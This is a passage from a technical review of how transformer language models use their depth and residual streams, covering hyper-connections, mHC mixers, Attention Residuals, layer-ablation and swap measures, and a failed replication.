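Each sublayer uses about two of the four streams, with an effective count that averages 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. At a given sublayer, the stream with the largest read weight is the same for an average of 87% of the tokens in a text, and the stream with the largest write weight is the same for 91%.

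The main stream changes with depth. Stream 0 or 1 has the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 sublayers in layers 0–21, and stream 2 or 3 does at 36 of the 42 in layers 22–42. For a given kind of map and sublayer, neighbouring layers have the same main stream 62.5% of the time, which produces short runs of layers that favour one stream. The main streams for reading and writing differ at 38% of sublayers, so a sublayer can take its input mostly from one stream and write its result mostly to another.

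The streams start out identical but diverge within the first layers. From layer 1 onwards, their average cosine similarity stays between about 0.24 and 0.56. They become more alike again towards the output, but never identical.

Zhao and colleagues measure mixing by the average absolute difference between a mixer and the identity matrix. This difference is 0.046 in layers 0–21 and 0.009 in layers 22–42. For a doubly stochastic mixer with four streams, twice the difference is the average fraction of each new stream that comes from the other three. On average, the streams therefore exchange about 9% of their contents at an early sublayer and 2% at a late one. Most of the early exchange happens in a few sublayers.

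If every late sublayer exchanged just 2%, spread evenly over the other streams, the 42 mixers together would shrink the differences between streams to about 36% of their original size. Mixers that each look like the identity can therefore still change the streams considerably over half the network, so the maps alone aren't enough to determine whether the late mixing matters.

### Removing mixers and routes

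Zhao and colleagues changed the trained model without training it further, then measured its perplexity on web text and its average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. When they removed read or write weights, they scaled up the remaining ones to keep the total the same.

| Change to the trained model | Perplexity | Increase | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | – | 84.2% |
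| Identity mixers in layers 22–42 | 11.37 | 1.9% | 84.3% |
| Identity mixers in layers 0–21 | 15.78 | 41% | not reported |
| Identity mixers everywhere | 15.88 | 42% | 80.9% |
| Average mixers in layers 0–21 | 11.18 | 0.2% | 84.0% |
| Three largest read weights only | 11.42 | 2.4% | 83.8% |
| Three largest write weights only | 11.46 | 2.7% | 84.2% |
| Two largest read weights only | 12.51 | 12% | 81.3% |
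| Two largest write weights only | 12.72 | 14% | 77.6% |

The late mixers are nearly dispensable, unlike the early ones. The size of the weights, usually a poor guide to importance, was a good one here. The early mixers are about five times as far from the identity as the late ones, and replacing them raised perplexity by 22 times as much. If damage grows with the square of the change, a fivefold change should do about 25 times the damage. Two measurements can't establish such a rule, but they are compatible with early mixers mattering more only because they mix more, without any special role for early layers.

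Replacing each early mixer with its average over a sample of web text did almost no harm, even though it changed the inputs to later sublayers. This helps to rule out the possibility that unfamiliar inputs alone explain the harm from replacing the early mixers with the identity. So the trained model depends on a particular pattern of exchange between streams at each early sublayer. The network computes this pattern afresh for each token, but it hardly needs to vary.

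An effective count can understate how many streams a sublayer needs. For reading and writing, the count was about two, but keeping only two streams per sublayer raised perplexity by 12% to 14%, while keeping three raised it by less than 3%. For example, shares of 0.65, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 have an effective count of 2.1, but the two smallest still make up 15% of the weight, and the model uses these maps 86 times in a row. Like DenseFormer's pruning test, this one had no comparison with random cuts.

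Most of the drop in the average score from keeping two write weights came from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Accuracy on it fell from 96% to 58%, while the average over the other five tests fell by only 0.4 points. GSM8K requires a worked answer, whereas the other tests are multiple-choice, so small errors may have accumulated as the model wrote. Two write weights would have seemed enough if the model had been tested only on multiple-choice questions.

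### One dominant stream in small models

Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found a different pattern in much smaller models. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, they trained four-stream models with 0.12 and 0.36 billion parameters, mainly using the exact mixers of Yang and Gao. In the smaller model, a single stream supplied most of the sublayers' input and received most of their output throughout much of the network, which they call stream collapse. The mixers were close to the identity except in the earliest layers.

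The favoured stream also had much longer vectors in deep layers, which could reinforce the imbalance. As a stream receives more updates, its vectors grow longer and contribute more to the next inputs, and it may then receive even more updates. From layer 4 on, the same stream also held most of the interpretable features that a separate analysis extracted. This finding is not fully independent of vector length, because the analysis assigns each feature to the stream where its reconstruction vector is longest. That favours a stream with longer vectors unless the lengths are equalised first.

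To test whether the mixing was useful, Alimaskina and colleagues held five of every six mixers at the identity. With the exact mixers, perplexity changed from 26.22 to 25.93 in the small model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the larger one. With ordinary mHC, it changed from 26.44 to 26.72 and from 24.61 to 24.45. These four changes have no consistent direction. On a different collection of web text, though, the larger model with exact mixers got noticeably worse, with perplexity rising from 50.95 to 55.15, so the mixing may have helped in ways that didn't show up on the training data.

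These models were trained under the restriction, like the sparse versions of DenseFormer, whereas Zhao and colleagues replaced mixers in a model that was already trained. DeepSeek-V4-Flash clearly depends on the early mixers it was trained with, but a new network might do well without them. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4-preview uses four streams with identity mixers, a variant that *GHC* (2026) calls Identity Hyper-Connections.

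### Ablation and rescue

A third trained model, with 781 million parameters, had four unequal streams, none of them dominant. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) set two of the streams to zero at one layer, then restored one of the two. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero if predictions are unchanged and grows as they move further from the originals. The maps stayed as they were in the undamaged model.

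With streams 0 and 2 removed, restoring only stream 2 undid 75% of the damage and restoring only stream 0 undid 81%. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that either stream can largely replace the other. With streams 1 and 3 removed, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage, but restoring stream 1 undid only 67%. The vectors in these streams had a similar geometry, so comparing geometry alone would not have revealed this difference.

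Recovery can be high even if one stream cannot replace the other. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the prediction. If two streams each push the prediction equally far in the same direction, removing both therefore produces four times the KL divergence of removing one. Restoring either then removes 75% of that divergence, even though the network never compensates for the loss. These ablations were too large for the arithmetic to be exact, but 75% is a better baseline than 0% or 50%. Copying stream 0 into stream 2, or swapping them, would better test whether they are interchangeable.

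### Scale, symmetry and the constraint

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has over 2,000 times as many parameters as the smallest model that Alimaskina and colleagues trained, and it was trained on about 25,000 times as many tokens. Training length may matter more than size. When they trained the small model on up to four times as much text, mixing between streams slowly increased, though it stayed weak in most layers. The collapsed state could therefore be an early stage that longer training partly undoes.

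Depth alone is an unlikely explanation. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash the main stream changes between neighbouring layers 37.5% of the time, and at that rate a 12-layer model would still switch about four times. Mixing also does not change steadily with model size. Li and colleagues describe a 27-billion-parameter mHC model from the DeepSeek team in which many entries of individual mixers lay between 0.05 and 0.5. This strong mixing left every entry of the product of the mixers over 30 layers between about 0.17 and 0.35. The streams of that model must therefore have lost most of their early differences, unlike those of the small models, whose mixers were near the identity.

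Symmetry at the start could also encourage collapse. All the streams begin as copies of the embedding, so a small accidental advantage may decide which one the network ends up using most. Alimaskina and colleagues tested this by multiplying each copy by its own learned scale, initially close to but not exactly 1. The lengths of the streams became more even, and perplexity fell in all four of their main comparisons, usually by 1% to 2%.

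In the larger ordinary mHC model, perplexity fell by far more, from 24.61 to 22.78, and holding most mixers at the identity then raised it to 24.35. Alimaskina and colleagues see this as a sign that mixing becomes useful once the streams differ. But the evidence comes mostly from this one model, because the same restriction changed perplexity by less than 1.5% in the other three and lowered it in one of them. The streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash also begin as identical copies but evidently don't collapse, so symmetry may make collapse easier without making it inevitable.

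The constraint on the mixers is a third possible explanation. Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, studied a 28-layer model with 0.75 billion parameters and three versions of the doubly stochastic mixer. In all three, the typical largest entry in a row was between 0.9 and 1, nearly always on the diagonal. They call this identity degeneration. They argue that any real mixing under the constraint makes the streams more alike, so the network learns to mix very little. Their own design allows negative entries while still preventing signals from growing. Its learned mixers were further from the identity, and it scored better on their tests.

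This is decent evidence that the constraint discourages mixing, though negative entries also let the network subtract one stream from another, which could explain the improvement. Li and colleagues give another reason mixers might stay where they started. Near the identity, the scores that produce the mixer have almost no effect on the loss, whatever the loss function, so plain gradient descent leaves that region very slowly. Optimisers that rescale small gradients, such as Adam, can leave it much faster, and mHC uses one.

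Fine-tuning experiments suggest that a network can perform best with its mixers at the identity, though both accounts treat the identity as a state in which the network gets stuck, or at least one it falls back on. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, added streams to an existing one-billion-parameter model and trained only the maps. Some mixers moved towards the identity during training, so they had not simply stayed at their starting values. Fixing all the mixers at the identity lowered the test loss from 1.35 to 1.33 with four streams, and from 1.32 to 1.27 with sixteen. Because its layers had learned to work with one stream, the model may have needed mixing less than one trained with several streams from the start.

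As Zhao and colleagues point out, the final weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash can't show whether its late mixers stayed near the identity because moving away offered little benefit or because the training signal was too weak to move them. Records of the mixers and their gradients during training would help distinguish these explanations. A more direct test would be to initialize the late mixers far from the identity and see whether training moves them back.

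### Separate streams without mixing

Liu and colleagues conclude that near-identity mixing quietly turns hyper-connections back into ordinary residual connections. That would be true if every sublayer also read and wrote all streams in the same proportions. But the path weight with identity mixers is

$$W(l,i) = r_l\,w_i$$

and this can still differ for every pair of sublayers.

Suppose sublayer 5 writes only to stream 2, the next twenty sublayers read and write only stream 1, and sublayer 26 reads stream 2. With identity mixers, the update from sublayer 5 has a path weight of 0 into the twenty sublayers in between and 1 into sublayer 26, which receives it undiluted. An ordinary residual network can't do this, because its sum gives every update a weight of 1 in every later input. Mixing would gradually destroy this separation. With the 0.9 and 0.1 mixer from earlier, stream 1 would hold 45%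 of the update after ten sublayers and stream 2 only 55%. So if a network uses its streams to keep updates separate, we should expect its mixers to be close to the identity.

Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) deliberately assigned different objectives to different streams in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*. They trained search models to match documents both by exact words and by meaning. In one version, each objective used its own half of the final streams, and in the other, both objectives used all of them. With two streams, separating the objectives raised the average score over 13 search tests from 0.431 to 0.449.

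In the last layers of the separated model, the streams for different objectives became less alike and the mixers moved closer to the identity. Fixing the mixers at the identity preserved the model's advantage, so Agarwal and colleagues attribute that advantage to reading from and writing to the streams. In the version without separate objectives, all the streams stayed highly similar throughout and so looked redundant.

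Adding streams can also help when the streams don't mix at all. In fine-tuning experiments by Oldenburg and colleagues, test loss with identity mixers, which exchange nothing between streams, fell from 1.36 with two streams to 1.33 with four, 1.31 with eight and 1.27 with sixteen. The larger versions also had many more trainable parameters, so the gains can't be attributed entirely to the extra streams.

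In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the mixers in the upper half are nearly unnecessary, yet the streams there point in different directions and the sublayers read and write them in different proportions. Each stream is the most used at some sublayers and the least used at others, so none is an obvious candidate for removal. Zhao and colleagues removed the weakest routes separately for each token and sublayer. Deleting one whole stream, or merging two from layer 22 on, would directly test whether the model could work with fewer.

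## Do the weights track how much depth a network uses?

A weight map can show late layers drawing on many earlier outputs even when the late layers contribute little to the result. Researchers can also measure what layers contribute without using connection weights, so they can include ordinary transformers, where every weight is 1. Late layers in ordinary transformers depend only weakly on one another. A September 2026 comparison of ten designs found stronger dependence in two designs with learned connections, which also gained the most from extra depth. The sizes of the weights in their maps were a poor guide to this difference.

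### Measuring depth use without weights

One measure is how far the state turns between two layers. The angular distance between the states after layers $l$ and $l+n$ is

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{|h_l|\,|h_{l+n}|}$$

which is 0 if they point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. An update at right angles to the sum and a fifth as long turns it by about 11 degrees, a distance of 0.06. In a pre-norm model, the distance between neighbouring layers therefore tends to shrink as the stream grows, whatever the updates contain.

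A second measure comes from skipping layer $s$ and recording how much the update of a later layer $l$ changes:

$$C(s,l) = \frac{|v_l - \bar{v}_l|}{|v_l|}$$

Here $v_l$ is the update in the intact model and $\bar{v}_l$ is the update when layer $s$ is missing. If an update of (3, 4) becomes (3, 1), the change has length 3 and the original has length 5, so the skip score is 0.6. It includes indirect effects, because every layer between $s$ and $l$ also receives a different input.

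Swapping two layers tests whether their order matters, as Veit and colleagues did with image networks. The swap score is the relative change in the loss:

$$P(l_1,l_2) = \frac{|\mathcal{L}(M) - \mathcal{L}(M_{\text{swap}(l_1,l_2)})|}{\mathcal{L}(M)}$$

where $M$ is the original model. If its loss is 2.76, a score of 0.15 means a change of 0.41, enough to multiply perplexity by about 1.5 if the loss goes up.

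The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output table to an intermediate state, as if the network ended there. Comparing the result with the model's actual prediction shows how early that prediction forms. However, an early state may contain the right information in a form that the output table can't decode.

### Weak late layers in ordinary models

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) applied most of these tests to Llama 3.1 70B, mainly on ten school-level maths problems. Around the middle of the network, updates became much shorter relative to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed later layers' updates, even when measured by the largest change across all tokens and problems, which should catch rare dependencies.

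But skipping these late layers changed the current prediction about as much as skipping early ones. Csordás and colleagues concluded that late layers make important refinements to the next-token prediction, mostly independently of one another. The logit lens supported this, since intermediate predictions started to approach the final one at about the same depth. A low skip score therefore doesn't mean the network can do without a layer.

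Another experiment removed one layer's update from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread. This amounts to setting one entry of the all-ones matrix to zero. Only a few pairs of layers interacted strongly, and some of those were far apart. Every connection in this model has a weight of 1, so the weights can't predict which connections matter.

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) gave the weakness of late layers its name. In several pre-norm models, deleting almost any single layer beyond about the 18th had little effect on scores in a broad multiple-choice test. In BERT-Large, which uses post-norm, late layers mattered more than early ones. Two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised showed the same contrast, which is good evidence that the placement of normalisation is part of the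 cause.

Sun and colleagues blame the growing residual stream, which makes late layers pass their input along almost unchanged. Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$ to slow the growth.

This remedy increases depth use by some measures but not others. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model with LayerNorm Scaling settled on its predictions at an earlier layer than an ordinary one. They had more success with models that start shallow and gain layers during training by copying the middle ones. On one reasoning task, the ordinary 24-layer model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The best grown model also raised accuracy on maths word problems from 13.8% to 18.6%, with the same validation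 loss.

The grown models relied more on their late layers, but swapping whole blocks of layers harmed them less than it harmed the ordinary model. Copied blocks probably end up with similar functions, so exchanging two of them does little harm even if the network needs both. A swap score therefore shows how different two layers are rather than how much the network uses them.

Conclusions about depth use can also depend on whether a study reports the fraction of layers in use or their number. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and called the layer effective if the loss rose by more than 10%. At a fixed width, all 12 layers of the shallowest model were effective, compared with 18 of 32 in the deepest. (These counts follow the paper's table; its text gives lower fractions, 0.75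 and 0.53.) The deepest model used a smaller fraction of its layers, but it had more effective layers and a lower perplexity, 13.47 against 13.72.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the fraction of layers a model uses stays roughly constant as models get larger, and doesn't rise with harder tasks or with training in long written reasoning. If so, larger models use more layers. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) cautions against reading a low normalised depth as evidence that a model uses few layers.

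### Trading width for depth

Adding layers normally adds parameters too, so a deeper model may improve just because it is bigger. In *DEPTHBENCH*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made their models narrower as they got deeper, keeping the total at about 400 million parameters. Each token's vector has 1,216 numbers in the 16-layer model and 896 in the 32-layer model.

Five of the ten designs are an ordinary pre-norm transformer and four variants that change its normalisation (Sandwich-LN, LayerNorm Scaling, DeepNorm and KEEL). The other five are hyper-connections and mHC, both with four streams, the full and block versions of Attention Residuals, and MoDA, in which attention can also read keys and values from earlier layers. Each model trained on about eight billion tokens of educational web text. Wang and colleagues chose learning rates separately for each design, and the best rate was the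 same at every depth they tried.

| | Pre-norm | Full Attention Residuals | Hyper-connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with 16 layers | 2.759 | 2.751 | 2.729 |
| Loss with 32 layers | 2.782 | 2.718 | 2.699 |
| Late pairs with a skip score above 0.45 | about 1% | about 16% | about 7% |
| Late pairs with a swap score above 0.15 | about 8% | about 46% | about 35% |

The last two rows are for the 32-layer models. Going from 16 to 32 layers raised perplexity by about 2% in the pre-norm model and lowered it by about 3% in the other two. Attention Residuals had almost no advantage over pre-norm at 16 layers, but at 32 layers its loss was 0.064 lower. Both designs kept improving up to 70 layers, with vectors of only 640 numbers.

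The rise for pre-norm means that its extra layers helped less than the width they replaced, not that they did nothing. When Muhtar and colleagues kept the width fixed, pre-norm models improved up to 32 layers, the deepest they trained. *LayerRoPE* reports that, in much deeper networks, pre-norm stopped improving only after 256 layers, whereas LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96.

Narrower models also have smaller embedding and output tables, which leaves more of the 400 million parameters for the layers. To rule this out as the cause, Wang and colleagues trained another set of models, each with about 300 million parameters in its layers. Full Attention Residuals and hyper-connections still improved with depth, although the deeper models were smaller overall.

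Models with the same parameter budget can still need different amounts of computation. Processing a text of 4,096 tokens takes about 3.0 trillion operations in the 16-layer shape and 4.4 trillion in the 70-layer shape. Extra computation alone can't explain the gains, since the pre-norm models also used more as they got deeper and didn't improve. But a company choosing between shapes would have to weigh a lower loss against slower processing and higher memory use.

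The other designs did not improve as steadily with depth. Block Attention Residuals had its lowest loss, 2.715, at 20 layers, and its loss rose to 2.730 by 32 layers. mHC was best at 24 layers. A design that stops gaining from depth can still be a good choice, since the 20-layer block model slightly beat the 32-layer full version.

### Strong dependence and large weights

The skip and swap figures in the table cover only the last three quarters of each network, because the first few layers matter in almost every design and would hide the differences between designs. That leaves about 280 pairs of layers in a 32-layer model. Skipping the earlier layer strongly affected the later one in about three of those pairs for pre-norm, 45 for Attention Residuals and 20 for hyper-connections.

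Wang and colleagues also mapped the connection weights for all three designs, using updates as the sources. The map for pre-norm is all ones, the map for Attention Residuals shows average shares, and the map for hyper-connections shows path weights. The path weights are largest between nearby sublayers but remain substantial over long distances.

The design with the fullest map therefore has the fewest strong dependencies. Attention Residuals has the most strong dependencies, although its weights must be much smaller on average. The output of a 32-layer model mixes 65 sources, so each source has an average weight of 0.015. Ranking the three designs by weight size would put them in the wrong order.

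The effect of removing a source depends on how much of a layer's input comes from it compared with everything else. In a pre-norm model, removing one update from a sum of thirty hardly changes the sum's direction, so the outputs of later layers should change little. If an Attention Residuals sublayer gives half its weight to one source, removing that source can change the sublayer's input drastically. The relative sizes of the weights in a row could therefore be informative even though their absolute sizes are not.

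The published comparison doesn't test this within a network. A direct test would check whether the pairs of layers with larger weights in one model also have higher skip scores. The single-connection version of the skip test that Csordás and colleagues used would suit this better than the full version, because the full score includes effects that travel through the layers in between. Wang and colleagues released their trained models, so the test wouldn't require training new ones.

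Some of the difference between designs may come from how the scores are computed for each one. For angular distance, the "state" of an Attention Residuals model is the mixture that a sublayer receives. Two consecutive mixtures can point in different directions because their queries select different sources, even if the layer between them adds almost nothing. If the skip score uses the same states, its "update" is also a difference between two mixtures, and part of a high score would come from changes in which sources the queries select.

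The effects of swapping layers are harder to compare too. Every connection in a pre-norm model has the same weight, so a swap changes only the order of the layers. In the other two designs, layers also have their own learned connections. A layer moved with its connections may read from sources or streams that don't suit its new position, and a layer moved without them has to use another layer's. Some of the sensitivity to swaps in these designs may therefore come from mismatched connections rather than from layers doing more specialised work.

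### Early layers that keep reading the embedding

For block Attention Residuals, the weights offer a possible explanation for why extra depth stops helping. The models divide their sublayers into eight blocks. In the first layers, the sum of the current block's earlier updates gets almost no weight, so each layer essentially rereads the embedding. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the first 2 layers of the 16-layer model, the first 5 of the 24-layer model and the first 8 of the 32-layer model.

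The paper calls the segment dead, but the segment's layers can still contribute because their updates go into block totals that later layers can read. The layers don't build on one another, so the segment works more like one wide layer than a stack of eight. The near-zero weights show a loss of sequential depth, but a deletion test would be needed to tell whether the updates are useful.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the current sum gets weight only once there are completed block totals for the network to read. This can't be the whole explanation, because the segment continues after the first total becomes available. In the 32-layer model, a block has eight sublayers, or four layers, so the first total is available from layer 5, but the segment continues to layer 8. Similarly, in the 24-layer model, the first block ends after three layers and the segment after five.

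The small shares might also understate what the current sum contributes. If the sum were 30 times as long as the embedding, it would contribute nearly a third as much with a share of 0.01 as the embedding would with a share of 0.99.

Javadov's ablations on another block model agree only in part, because its early layers relied on the current state as well as the embedding.

Full Attention Residuals at 32 layers had a loss of 2.718, only 0.012 lower than the block version with its eight-layer segment. The segment can't raise the loss much at this depth, unless some other advantage of the block version offsets it. Training the 32-layer model with smaller blocks at the start would show how much of the gap the segment causes.

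### Mixers that merge the streams

The mHC results show how a network can lose separate routes even if each mixer has little effect on its own. Wang and colleagues multiplied together all the mixers in each model and calculated the effective rank of the product. With four streams, the effective rank is 4 if the product preserves four independent directions equally well, and close to 1 if one direction dominates. It was between 1.44 and 1.65 for mHC, compared with 2.53 to 2.81 for ordinary hyper-connections.

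mHC's mixers leave the average of the streams unchanged, so the effective rank would be about 1.6 if the differences between streams shrank to 4% of their original size. To shrink them that much, each of the 64 mixers in a 32-layer model would need to draw only 3.7% of each stream from the other three.

Initialization doesn't explain why the streams merged. At the start of training, each mixer exchanged only about 0.1% of every stream, so 64 mixers in a row would preserve about 92% of the differences between streams. The extra mixing arose during training, which shows that mHC networks don't always keep their streams as nearly separate as they were at the start. This adds to the evidence from the small models of Alimaskina and colleagues, whose individual mixers were mostly close to the identity.

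Wang and colleagues suggest that this loss of separate routes is why mHC gains less from depth than ordinary hyper-connections, and why swapping its layers does less harm. That's plausible, but the effective rank was low at every depth they tested, so the loss of routes doesn't explain why mHC improved up to 24 layers and then stopped improving.

The product of all the mixers also overstates the loss for most updates. An update from halfway through the network passes through only about 32 mixers, which at the same rate would preserve 20% of the differences instead of 4%. Updates from nearby layers remain much more distinct. Unlike ordinary hyper-connections, mHC also prevents read and write weights from being negative. Separating the effect of this constraint from the effect of the mixers would require an experiment that changed only the mixers.

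### Deleting a layer gives a different answer

Deleting one layer at a time had similar effects on hyper-connections and pre-norm. In both designs, deleting the first layer lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by far the most, while deleting most later layers lowered it only modestly. Full Attention Residuals was sensitive to the loss of more of its layers, especially the first and the last.

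With hyper-connections, therefore, swapping many of the late pairs did harm, but deleting most late layers one at a time did little. These results are compatible because deleting a layer only removes its update, and other layers may supply a similar one. A swap makes two layers process unfamiliar inputs and add the results to the streams, which can do more harm than adding nothing.

The two tests also measured different outcomes. The swap score uses the loss, which changes with even small shifts in the probability of each token. The deletion test uses accuracy, which changes only when the model picks a different answer, so a deletion could noticeably worsen the model's predictions but barely change its accuracy. Reporting the loss after each deletion would show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference.

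Under the logit lens, predictions from pre-norm and hyper-connections approached the final one smoothly, although the early states of hyper-connections were further from it. Predictions from Attention Residuals approached it much less regularly. However, the lens decoded the mixture intended for the next layer, while the final prediction comes from a mixture with its own query. The decoded prediction could therefore jump around because successive layers draw on different sources, without the model's estimate of the next token changing.

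### Thresholds, scale and cause

The cut-offs of 0.45 and 0.15 can make the differences between designs look larger than they are. Suppose skip scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the average is 0.22, about 1% of pairs exceed 0.45, and if it is 0.35, about 16% do. A moderate shift in the average would then increase the count about sixteenfold. Publishing the averages, or the counts at several cut-offs, would make the result easier to judge. The difference in swaps depends less on rare extremes, since nearly half the pairs in Attention Residuals pass the cut-off.

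The learning rate also affects the measurements. Wang and colleagues used the same rate for all the angular-distance maps, although LayerNorm Scaling works best at a rate five times as high. They found that the pattern for LayerNorm Scaling changed with the rate, so a single map may reflect the training recipe as much as the network's design.

The evidence is weaker for larger models. Full Attention Residuals also benefited from depth at 200 to 500 million parameters and at 1.6 billion. Hyper-connections benefited in the smaller models, though one 500-million-parameter run became unstable, and they showed no clear benefit at 1.6 billion. The 1.6-billion-parameter models all used the same untuned learning rate, so poor tuning could explain the lack of a clear benefit.

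The results show a correlation between dependence and gains from depth, based mostly on two designs. Between those two, the relationship is reversed, since Attention Residuals has more strong dependencies but hyper-connections has the lower loss. Better access to earlier outputs might improve the model and, as a side effect, make its layers more dependent on one another. To test whether the dependence itself helps, researchers would need to vary it within one design, for example by restricting which sources late layers can read, and see whether the gain from depth changes.

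### A failed replication at 1–3 billion parameters

In the same retest of transformer modifications where DenseFormer had shown no effect, Zhao and colleagues found that Attention Residuals made models worse. Average accuracy over twelve tasks fell from 48.3% to 42.2% at 1.2 billion parameters and from 49.9% to 43.2% at 3 billion. The smaller model's loss rose from 2.489 to 2.817, which means 39% higher perplexity. Random variation between training runs can't explain a difference this large.

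Model size probably doesn't explain the result, because the Kimi Team and others found gains in much larger models and Wang and colleagues found them in smaller ones. The replication didn't tune the learning rate for each design, but in DepthBench the best rate was the same for pre-norm and Attention Residuals. Its model was also wide for its depth, and in DepthBench Attention Residuals had only a tiny advantage at such proportions. That could explain a missing gain but not a large loss.

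The implementation is a more likely explanation. Zhao and colleagues report that they checked it line by line against the original formula, but unlike the original, their version divides the scores by about 45, the square root of the vector's width, and starts the queries at random values. With that division, queries would have to be about 45 times as long to produce the same shares, so the shares may have stayed close to equal.

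Even that shouldn't have made the model so much worse, because weighting separate updates equally amounts to an ordinary pre-norm transformer. The replication describes one query per layer, whereas the original has one per sublayer. It also describes its sources as the "output" of each layer, which could mean cumulative states rather than separate updates. Weighting states equally would overweight early updates, because later states include them too. *Delta Attention Residuals* also reported worse results than a standard transformer for a version it described as using states.

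The same study found that hyper-connections lowered accuracy by two points at 1.2 billion parameters and failed to train at 3 billion. But its version had only two streams, one of them a moving average of earlier updates, and left out the original design's learned mixing. These results are therefore weak evidence about the four-stream design in DepthBench.

For Attention Residuals, a weight map of the failed model would help find the fault. Nearly equal weights would suggest a problem with the scaling of the scores or the choice of sources, while sharply uneven weights would suggest that the model had learned a harmful pattern. Running the two implementations with the same data and model shape would then show whether the code or the training recipe was responsible.
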